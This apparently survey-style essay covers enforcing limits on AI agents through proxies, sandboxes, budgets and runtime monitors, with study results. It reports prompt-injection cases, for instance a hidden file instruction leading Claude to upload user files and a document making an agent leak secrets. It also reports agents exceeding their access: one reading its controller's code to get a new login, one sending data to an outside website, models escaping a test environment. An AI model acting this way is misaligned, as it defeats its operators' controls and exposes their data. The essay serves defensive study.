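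Separate hardware addresses the risk that the agent could take control of the computer running the check. *Airlock* (2026) puts the check and the credentials in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer that the processor isolates from other software on the same machine. The design assumes that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls its own kernel, and even that the host computer's software is helping it. The trusted base is the hardware, its firmware and the protected machine. The design does not cover physical attacks, and a flaw in the protected machine would still defeat it.

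### One payment, step by step

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent's tools in a small virtual machine whose only network connection leads to a proxy. The proxy holds the bank credential outside the machine. The stationery firm's €320 bill arrives.

1. The model requests `pay_supplier` with supplier `S-114` and the amount 320. The payment tool asks for a credential, as it would on any computer, and receives a random string called a handle. The handle is valid for this tool call, this bank and one payment.
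2. The tool sends the request to the proxy with the handle attached.
3. The proxy reads the request and fixes its arguments so that nothing can change them later. It confirms that the supplier is in the register and that 320 is above 0 and no more than 500. It takes the bank account number from the register, not from the agent.
4. The proxy confirms that the handle belongs to this call and that nobody has used it, then cancels it.
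5. The credential holder replaces the handle with a real credential that expires within minutes, and the proxy sends the payment to the bank.
6. The bank replies. The proxy removes anything the agent doesn't need, such as the company's balance, and passes on the confirmation.

The two versions of the request look roughly like this:

```
agent's machine to proxy:  pay S-114, EUR 320
                           authorization: handle-7f3a

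proxy to bank:             pay [account from register], EUR 320
                           authorization: [short-lived bank credential]
```

A request for €4,800 stops at step 3. If the agent's code found a connection that avoided the proxy, the bank would still refuse the payment, because the code doesn't have the credential. A copied handle is useless for the same reason. This makes complete mediation easier to achieve, since the operator only has to make sure that requests without the credential fail, not find every route to the bank. Withholding the credential doesn't help with a tool that needs none, such as one that posts to a public website.

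### Instructions compared with enforcement

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy shows an agent only the tools its role permits, and checks again when the agent calls one. Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund.

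With every tool visible and no guidance, the three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rate was 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the proxy in place, the rate was zero for all three.

The zero follows from the design, since the models never saw the forbidden tools. The other rates probably overstate how often instructions fail, because the experiment made the models choose a tool and didn't let them refuse. Uppala also gave the models 100 requests that they couldn't fulfil with their permitted tools and let them decline. Given only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of these cases, compared with 13% for Llama. The proxy also permits or blocks whole tools without checking their arguments, so it wouldn't enforce the invoice agent's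 €500 cap.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a boundary that can do more than allow or refuse. It can narrow a query before sending it, then remove records or hide fields in the reply before the model sees them. The group works at the company Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the design. They ran 71 tasks on simulated versions of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The whole study, including some side comparisons, had 3,621 trials. The main results were:

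| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same rules plus the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took place | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent fulfilled the task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the agents more discreet in their answers but barely changed what they read or did. When Millstone and colleagues gave each family of similar tasks equal weight, the boundary reduced the failure rate by 41 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 28 to 55. They also had another language model review Claude Sonnet's messages, but the failure rate was still 58.6% because the review came after the agent had read the data or made the change.

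In 12 of the 71 tasks, the agent was asked to do something that the policy blocked or held for approval. If agents without the boundary completed these 12 tasks about as often as the rest, they account for roughly 13 of the 18 percentage points by which completion fell. A language model judged whether the agent had fulfilled each task. The tasks were chosen so that the policy would usually intervene, so completion would probably fall less in ordinary work.

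No check on data could prevent the few remaining failures. Four answers contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents had worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual address format.

Another system, FORGE, records which messages and documents could have influenced each action and consults that record before the action runs. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write its rules in a logic language called Datalog. One of them is, in effect,

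$$\text{deny}(a) \Leftarrow \text{external}(a) \wedge \text{tainted}(a) \wedge \text{secret}(a),$$

which blocks any message to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it. In five trials, a GPT-4.1-mini agent with instructions not to leak data followed a malicious document and sent out secret plans every time. With FORGE it never did, and it still completed all five harmless tasks. In 15 trials of a system that assesses drug side effects, GPT-4.1 agents queried a US Food and Drug Administration database 40 times without the approval they needed. FORGE eliminated these queries, and all 15 answers remained correct. The blocked agents registered for approval and tried again.

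On the AgentDojo prompt injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time against a GPT-4o agent using FORGE, compared with 14.1% against one that repeats the user's request after each tool result as a defence. Completion of ordinary tasks was also lower with FORGE, at 62.5% compared with 83.7%. A much simpler filter, in which a language model picks the permitted tools from the user's request, reduced the attack success rate to 3.1% with 73.4% of ordinary tasks completed. Whether FORGE's further reduction of about two percentage points in attack success justifies a loss of about eleven points in task completion depends on what the agent can damage.

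Enforcement sometimes helps an agent do its job. In simulated airline customer service, average task success for three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with Palumbo and colleagues' system, probably because refusals came with reasons the agent could act on. Most of the gain came from GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse.

Developers have released stronger models since these three experiments, so instructions alone probably fail less often now. Failure rates with enforcement depend less on the model, but only for actions that pass through the check. FORGE, for instance, attaches to the functions that an agent's program uses for tool calls and web requests, so its guarantees don't cover communication by other means.

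### Why files and the network need limits together

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a programmer's own computer and originally asked for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that replaced many of these requests. The agent can change files only in the project's folder and can reach only approved internet addresses, through a proxy outside the sandbox. The operating system applies both limits to every program that a command starts.

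The limits on file access and network access protect each other. An agent that can read the programmer's private keys and reach any network address can send the keys out, even if it can't change any files. An agent that has no network access but can change any file could get a connection by altering a part of the system that runs outside the sandbox.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not attacks stopped. Fewer prompts may still make people safer, because users were approving about 93% of the prompts they saw.

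Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, shows how much the sandbox's protection depends on settings. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, whereas Claude Code's built-in file tools rely on its permission system. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, so the network limit is the main protection for secrets. The proxy filters connections by site name and doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't check what the agent sends to an approved site. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it, unless the operator has chosen a setting that makes Claude Code stop instead. The model can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, but this needs the user's approval, and the operator can forbid it. A company that wants a fixed limit would have to change these last two defaults.

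The web version of Claude Code also keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. When the agent saves work to GitHub, a site that stores software projects, it sends a limited credential to a proxy. The proxy checks that the work is going to the project's permitted branch and then attaches the real access token.

### What two makers learned

Anthropic uses a different barrier for each of three products. The chatbot at claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code uses the sandbox. Claude Cowork, which does office work on a user's computer, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Anthropic reasons that programmers can often judge whether a command is safe but most office workers can't, so Cowork needs a barrier that doesn't depend on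 the user's judgement.

Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the program that runs the agent outside and left only the code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the machine still restricts the code. However, the program, which handles the model's requests, now runs directly on the user's computer and has to be trusted.

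One failure involved an address on the approved list, that of Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's files to somebody else's account on that service, because the proxy checked the address but not the account. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. As with the agent's tools, permission to contact a service includes everything the service will do in response.

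In an internal exercise, a colleague tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending out a file of credentials. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so training a model to follow its user and distrust documents would have given little protection. Limits on file access and network connections would have blocked the transfer, whoever gave the instruction.

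Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, engineers at Microsoft, published a similar account in August 2026, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*. Their Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. They describe two incidents in which the agent involved was not under attack. Early versions ran the agent's code on the same machine as the program that controlled it. When a GitHub token expired during a test, the agent read that program's source code, worked out how it logged in, and got a researcher to complete a new login. Another agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition website.

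Microsoft then moved each agent's code and tools into its own virtual machine, which can reach only approved addresses. It chose virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. The tools authenticate with single-use handles like those in the invoice example. Currently, the agent can read without approval, a person must approve each change, and the system blocks deletions.

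An agent given no credentials can still find secrets in the data it reads. One agent found a customer's password in a software project, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them. Microsoft also found that an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel, and that a tool's provider could expand what the tool did after Microsoft approved it. These accounts are valuable because the makers describe their own mistakes, but neither includes a controlled test of the finished design.

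### If the check itself has a flaw

The guarantee holds only if the enforcement software has no flaw the system can exploit. For most of computing's history, few people had both the skill and the time to find new flaws in well-made software, so operators had some protection even when such flaws existed. AI systems have weakened that protection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

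*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base. Anything the agent can send requests to must withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must safely handle any request from a malicious program. The paper recommends small, single-purpose components because they leave less to attack.

Most current designs trust a large amount of code. Anderson's panel considered an operating system of its day too large to analyse, and the Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code, although only part of it runs on any one computer. Zheng and colleagues keep the program that translates their rules outside the trusted base, but they still have to trust the kernel. A virtual machine helps because it gives the agent its own kernel, and a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself give the agent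 control of the host.

Building a barrier also takes a lot of work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that a built-in sandbox takes several thousand lines. One agent, Pi, deliberately has none. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is reasonable if whoever runs Pi adds a real boundary, but many users probably won't.

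Anthropic advises operators to prefer standard components. In its products, the widely used isolation software held, but a proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Surviving years of attacks by people is good evidence that software can resist people, but weaker evidence that it can resist AI systems that search for flaws faster and more thoroughly. Operators also can't avoid custom code entirely, because no standard component has the invoice agent's €500 cap built in.

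Custom rules are a good candidate for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code is correct, which leaves no wrong answers to find. The difficulty is in the components that the verified code connects to. Millstone and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, an added restriction can never give an agent more access, and they tested their code against the model in 352 cases. During the experiment, the simulated service behind the boundary mishandled some of the combined queries. This affected 116 trials, and in 65 of them the service applied too broad a filter. Leaving those trials out barely changed the results, but the proof had assumed that the service would work correctly.

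Independent layers are useful because a proof can't cover everything. For two barriers $A$ and $B$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}).$$

If two safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If the same flaw breaks both, the chance is 1 in 100. Cowork has six isolation mechanisms, but the virtual machine's kernel enforces four of them, so an agent that took over that kernel could disable all four. The other two work from outside the virtual machine and would remain.

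Even barriers with no code in common aren't fully independent when the same system attacks both, because a system good enough to find a flaw in one is more likely to find a flaw in the other. Barriers are more independent if they belong to different organisations and depend on different facts. The company could ask its bank to refuse any payment above €500 from the account that the invoice agent uses, and have clerks pay larger bills from another account. The bank would then stop a payment of €4,800 that got through a flaw in the proxy, but it wouldn't stop ten payments of €480.

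## Limiting sequences of permitted actions

The invoice agent's rules have the same weakness as the bank's limit. If the agent makes 40 payments in a day, all within the €500 cap, it can spend €20,000, a total that nobody wrote down or approved. To limit the total, the enforcement point has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

### A budget and an ordering rule

Suppose the operator limits the agent's total payments to all suppliers to €5,000 a day. The operator also adds a rule that once the agent has edited a supplier's record, it may not pay that supplier until accounts staff have confirmed the edit, because a sudden change of address may come from someone impersonating the supplier.

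Let $s$ be the total paid today and $E$ the set of suppliers whose edits staff haven't confirmed. The check allows a payment of $v$ euros to supplier $k$ only if

$$0 < v \leq 500, \qquad s + v \leq 5000, \qquad k \notin E.$$

After each allowed payment, the check adds $v$ to $s$. An edit adds the supplier to $E$, and staff confirmation removes it. The run below starts in the afternoon, when the agent has already paid €4,100.

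| Step | Event | Decision | Paid today ($s$) | Unconfirmed ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay S-114 €320 | Allow | €4,420 | None |
| 2 | Edit S-207's postal address | Allow | €4,420 | S-207 |
| 3 | Pay S-207 €450 | Refuse, because staff haven't confirmed the edit | €4,420 | S-207 |
| 4 | Pay S-130 €480 | Allow | €4,900 | S-207 |
| 5 | Pay S-130 another €480 | Refuse, because the total would be €5,380 | €4,900 | S-207 |
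| 6 | Staff confirm S-207's new address | | €4,900 | None |
| 7 | Pay S-207 €450 | Refuse, because the total would be €5,350 | €4,900 | None |

The rules on single calls would have let through every call in the table. The budget reduces the most that the agent can misspend in a day from €20,000 to €5,000. It doesn't check whether the company owes a bill, so a thief who controls the agent could still take €5,000 every day until someone notices. It also delays genuine payments, such as S-207's bill, which has to wait until tomorrow because other payments have used up the budget.

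A budget can also apply to each recipient. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily cap on the total sent to any one person, with a trusted clock supplying the date. If the agent supplied the date, it could put a different date on every payment, and each payment would count against a fresh budget.

Simultaneous payments can also break a budget. If two payments of €300 arrive together when the total is €4,600, a poorly designed check may compare each with the old total and allow both, which brings the total to €5,200. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, reserves the largest amount an action could use before the action starts and corrects the figure afterwards. If it can't determine how much the action used, it counts the full reservation as used.

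If an agent hands work to another agent and gives it a copy of its budget, the two can spend the same money twice. *Concordat* (2026) instead moves part of the first agent's allowance to the second. In an early version, an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent. Such mistakes are easy to make, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

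### What a check on one run can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established a general limit on rules like these. A monitor, in Schneider's sense, watches the steps of one run and stops the run before a step that would break the policy. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation becomes definite at some point in the run. If $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable runs, then $\Gamma$ is a safety property when

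$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

In words, if a run $\sigma$ is unacceptable, then after some number of steps $i$, no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable. Without such a point, the monitor would have to either stop a run that might still become acceptable or let an unacceptable run continue forever.

Schneider writes these policies as automata, which are simple machines that move between states as they read each step the program takes. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states to track whether the program has read a file yet.

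| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the run | Allow |

The check on the invoice agent is a larger automaton of the same kind, with $s$ and $E$ as its state. Schneider also showed that monitors running together enforce all their policies, so the operator can write and test the budget and the ordering rule separately.

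A policy that every supplier must eventually get paid isn't a safety property, because however long a bill has waited, it could still be paid later. In Schneider's example, once a shop has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the goods, but it can't make the shop deliver them.

Even some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor that stops the agent. "Pay every bill within 30 days" is a safety property, since a bill still unpaid on day 31 is a definite violation, but stopping the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing. *MENTOR* (2026), a monitor for tool-using agents, offers a partial substitute by blocking an agent's call to declare its task finished while required steps remain. This prevents the agent from ending with a false claim of success, though the agent may still never finish.

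Schneider's monitors end the run at a violation, whereas most checks on AI agents refuse the call and let the agent continue. Ray proves a matching result for these checks, assuming the facts they rely on are correct. A check can enforce a policy without ever interfering with a compliant run exactly when the policy is a safety property and the check has enough memory to recognise which beginnings of a run are acceptable. *Sapien* (2026) applies this idea by allowing a call only if the history plus that call is the beginning of a permitted sequence.

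### Shields

The check sometimes has to block an action that breaks no rule itself, because the action would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the company's account holds €900 and a direct debit of €600 is due tonight. A payment of €400 would break no rule when made and would leave €500 in the account, but the debit would then overdraw the account whatever the agent did next. To prevent this, the check has to block the €400 payment, which requires information about the debit.

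Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, use a check called a shield for such cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) generates shields automatically from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The usual method starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that don't break the rule, then repeatedly removes states from which the program can't be sure of staying inside the set:

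$$W_{i+1} = \{\, x \in W_i : \text{some action in } x \text{ can lead only to states in } W_i \,\}.$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are those from which the program can stay safe indefinitely. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of them. In the example, the first round removes the state with €500 in the account and the debit still due. The shield therefore blocks the payment that leads there but lets the agent wait.

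A shield works regardless of how the learning program works, and in the 2017 experiments shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones. But the shield depends on the model of the environment. If the model records the debit as €400 and the bank takes €600, the shield will allow the payment and the account will go overdrawn. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reliance on a fixed model, assumed to be correct, as a key limitation of existing methods.

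Learning the model from data doesn't fully solve the problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. Another option is a deliberately cautious model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) used one in a driving simulator that matched reality most of the time. The model was good enough for the system to keep to the safety rule in those experiments, but it would need tuning for each new application. Caution also blocks useful actions, so some researchers prefer shields that allow a small probability of harm, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

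A shield is probably practical only for the parts of an agent's work that follow simple, known rules. A bank balance is easy to model, but nobody has a reliable model of how suppliers, colleagues and websites will respond to an agent's messages.

### Policies about pairs of runs

Schneider noticed that some policies can't be checked one run at a time. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for AI agents.

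In the main example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The times it offers may depend on which slots are free, but not on why the others are taken. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free, and the assistant offers slot 10 when another slot holds an ordinary meeting but slot 11 when that other slot holds a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but a colleague who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from the offer.

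Pandey and colleagues call this a compositional authorization failure. They define it as a run, or a group of runs, in which the local check allows every action but the result violates the user's overall policy. Their overall policy covers the user's intent, the purpose of each disclosure, where data came from, what the user consented to, and delegated authority. A check on one run can cover most of this if it records enough. The rule about purpose is the exception. A set of runs $S$ satisfies it if, for all runs $t$ and $t'$ in $S$,

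$$\text{low}(t) = \text{low}(t') \;\wedge\; D(\text{hi}(t)) = D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\text{obs}(t')).$$

Here $\text{low}$ is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, $\text{hi}$ is the private information the assistant may read, and $\text{obs}$ is what it discloses. $D$ keeps only the private information that the purpose covers, in this case whether each slot is free, and $\alpha$ keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter, such as the slots offered. If two runs agree on everything the assistant may take into account, those parts of its disclosure must be the same in both.

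A policy on sets of runs is called a hyperproperty. This one is a "2-safety" hyperproperty because two finite runs are enough to show a violation.

The central theorem is that a monitor cannot detect any violation of this rule if it judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm. Any run $t$ has the same inputs and the same disclosure as itself, so the set $\{t\}$ satisfies the rule and an alarm about $t$ would be false. The monitor therefore has to accept every run, including both runs in every violating pair.

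This holds however sophisticated the monitor is, but it relies on a very strict definition of "false alarm", under which every alarm about a single run is false. Another of their theorems is more informative about real agents, whose output varies at random. An offer of slot 11 might come from an assistant that is avoiding the interview, or from one that picks a free slot by chance. A monitor that sees one offer but not the assistant's private reasons can't always tell which. Even comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence.

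### Nine judges and two live agents

Pandey and colleagues tested whether language models miss this kind of leak by asking nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to approve or block each step of a leaking run. Each model judged ten scenarios three times. Eight models blocked nothing in their 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 trials, but it also blocked a step in one of 30 trials with no leak.

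All nine judges blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in every trial, so they weren't approving everything. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. Every pair contained the leak, so the results don't show how often a judge would accuse an assistant of leaking data when it had only broken a tie between two free slots.

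Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six defences, without running them. They sorted failures into eight classes. Approving each tool call separately covers none of the classes, CaMeL covers five, and two systems that track the flow of information, Fides and SAFEFLOW, cover seven. All six miss the class that requires comparing runs.

Their live experiment tested a failure that a check on one run can catch. An agent running Qwen3-30B was allowed to share calendar information up to a total limit, and each disclosure was acceptable by itself. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the failures and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. The running total is the same remedy as the daily payment budget, so this result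 isn't evidence for or against the theorem. A second agent, running Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

They also looked for the leak itself in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by changing only the private reason between runs. They found no leak in 80 runs, so the true rate is probably below 3.7%. Their first analysis had wrongly reported a leak because it relied on a program that counted a particular word, although the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Comparing runs is therefore useful only if one compares the right parts of the output.

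To detect such leaks, an operator has to accept false alarms or compare runs, either during operation or in a separate audit. Preventing them may be easier. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the assistant never learns why a slot is busy and can't act on the reason. The operator could also require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, so that any two permitted runs with the same free slots produce the same offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that monitoring one run at a time is enough when the rules leave the agent no such choice.

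### Following data from step to step

Many harmful sequences happen within one run, and a check can catch them if it keeps the right records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it is forbidden. The paper calls this a cumulative authorization failure.

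Their monitor records where each file came from. If the agent writes a file $z'$ after reading the inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor gives it all of their ancestry:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

Before a file is sent out, the monitor checks the sources it was derived from against the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In the tests, the software blocked files that returned "violation" or "unknown".

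The test set had 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs for each of two small models. Without the monitor, Llama-3.1-8B carried out a forbidden effect in 52 malicious runs and Qwen3-8B in 58. With the monitor, these figures fell to 6 and 7. Each model also completed four fewer harmless runs, out of 104 and 110.

In a separate test, the monitor identified 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It identified 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without any accumulated record. Against a set of attacks designed to evade it, the monitor identified 60 of 80. These cases were scripted, so detection could be worse against an attacker who adapts to each refusal.

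Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people could catch these violations. Each of 80 volunteers judged six harmful and six harmless requests, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
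| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the history. The better arrangement may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When the monitor has complete records, it is therefore a better safeguard than a human reviewer.

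*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses written rules about combinations of tools. In one case, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and each call is permitted on its own, but the sequence sends private records to an outside service, so the rules block the second call. The system first describes each tool using its documentation, behaviour in a test environment and source code. A logic program then combines these facts with the current task and the agent's earlier actions.

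Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several. The full rules gave the correct answer in all 20. When they removed the rules about combinations from a version written in ordinary code, that version still got every single-action scenario right but allowed four harmful sequences. The same people wrote the rules and the scenarios, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software does what they intended. The four failures are better evidence that checks on single actions can't replace rules about sequences.

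### When the agent changes its own plan

An agent working on a long task often sets itself new subgoals, which can depart from what the user approved. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the software and to direct customer traffic to the selected version, but it must not do both unless someone has reviewed that version. After selecting the unreviewed version, the agent replaces its goal with "make the production site respond", which omits the review. A check that keeps no record of earlier actions would then let the agent redirect the traffic, because that action is permitted on its own.

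Zhu and Wang require approval for each change of plan as well as each action. The user first approves a task contract, which includes the permitted sequences of actions. To add or replace a subgoal, the agent submits a structured description of it. Separate software approves the new subgoal only if, among other conditions,

$$K_{\text{new}} \subseteq K_{\text{parent}} \cap t^{-1}L.$$

$K_{\text{new}}$ contains the sequences of actions that could follow under the new subgoal, and $K_{\text{parent}}$ contains those that its parent goal allows. $t^{-1}L$ contains the sequences that the contract still permits after the actions $t$ already taken. A new subgoal can therefore narrow what the agent may do next but can't widen it. The agent's explanation of the subgoal doesn't affect the decision.

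They tested this on 48 pairs of scripted cases, each with one plan that stayed within the task and one that drifted from it. A plain list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifting plans reach a forbidden state. A check of the final state identified those 33, but only after the damage was done. A check of the complete sequence of actions prevented all 33, but let through 11 other drifting plans, including some that used more resources than the user had approved. The full system stopped all 48 drifting plans and completed all 48 legitimate ones. No language model chose the actions, so the experiment tests the checking software and gives little evidence of how often real agents drift.

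### What history-aware rules cost

A check that uses history needs an accurate record of that history. If the invoice agent's daily total returns to zero whenever the checking service restarts, the agent can exceed its daily budget. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats a trustworthy record of where data came from as a prerequisite for such rules. Gaps in the record also block harmless work. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record and blocked every "unknown" result, the agent completed 76.7% of harmless runs, compared with 83.3% when it had a full record.

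Some rules need facts that ordinary software can't extract. *MENTOR* uses a language model to label text, and *Sapien* passes some conditions to a language-model classifier. This makes the rules more flexible, but it puts a language model back in the trusted base. Rules based on totals and recorded events don't need a language model.

Checking each new action against a rule is usually quick. Hossain and colleagues' monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check. Working out in advance what a set of rules permits can be much harder. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether each is zero, no algorithm can always determine whether the rules will ever refuse anything. An algorithm can always determine this for a more limited kind of rule, in which counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed limit. The invoice budget is a rule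 of this kind, but it wouldn't be if refunds reduced the total.

Checking plans is expensive for a different reason. If several subgoals with $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_m$ actions run at the same time, their actions can mix in as many as

$$\frac{(\ell_1 + \cdots + \ell_m)!}{\ell_1! \cdots \ell_m!}$$

different orders. For two subgoals of ten actions each, this is 184,756, and for three it is about 5.6 trillion. Zhu and Wang's software accepts at most 64 goals and 256 possible sequences per goal, and refuses anything larger.

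People also have to write the rules, and Ravindran and Deochake found writing them a bigger burden than running them. They had to define the vocabulary, decide on exceptions for legitimate work and test the results. Cautious rules also restricted useful tools. When their system had the most detailed information about each tool, it rejected two of eight harmless tools and restricted the other six.

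The loss can be severe when a language model supplies the facts. In one of Ray's experiments, a strict gate that relied on a small model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded.

Refusing a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the lenient gate. In 29 of them an attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 22 an attack succeeded only with it. Some of those 22 may be chance differences between the two runs. Others may have happened because the agent tried something else after a refusal and the gate let it through. Ending the run at the first refusal, as Schneider's monitors do, would prevent further attempts, but one mistaken refusal would leave the rest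 of the day's invoices unpaid.

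## Controlling who can widen the list

When a refused call leaves invoices unpaid, somebody will want to change the list. People often add to an agent's permitted actions by clicking a button in the middle of a task, so a fixed list limits the agent only if changes to it are also controlled. If any clerk can raise the invoice agent's €500 cap, the agent can pay any amount that a clerk in a hurry will approve.

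### How the list grows

The smallest change is a one-off approval. If the agent asks to pay €620, which is above its cap, and a clerk agrees, the approval covers only that payment. The written list stays the same, but if clerks approve every request above the cap, the cap no longer limits the agent's payments.

Some agents also offer to remember the user's answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asked to run a short script, and one of the answers the user could choose was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Because `sed -i` edits files, a user who chose that answer to get one word changed would also have approved edits to other files.

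A list can come to permit more actions without anyone editing it. Suppose one entry allows every tool in the company's accounting software. If the software's maker adds a tool for deleting suppliers, the agent gets that tool too. The operator can avoid this by naming each permitted action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, tested such a rule on a simulated trading system, where the software refused a request to trade a new kind of financial product because nobody had declared that action.

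Something similar happens when an agent uses a person's login. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents on a user's computer run with that user's privileges. If the user gains access to the payroll folder, so does the agent, even though nobody decided it should.

An agent may also hand part of its work to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent starts with the software's default permissions instead of a subset of its parent's, it may be able to do things that its parent can't. The parent can then ask the sub-agent to do them.

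### Delegation may only narrow

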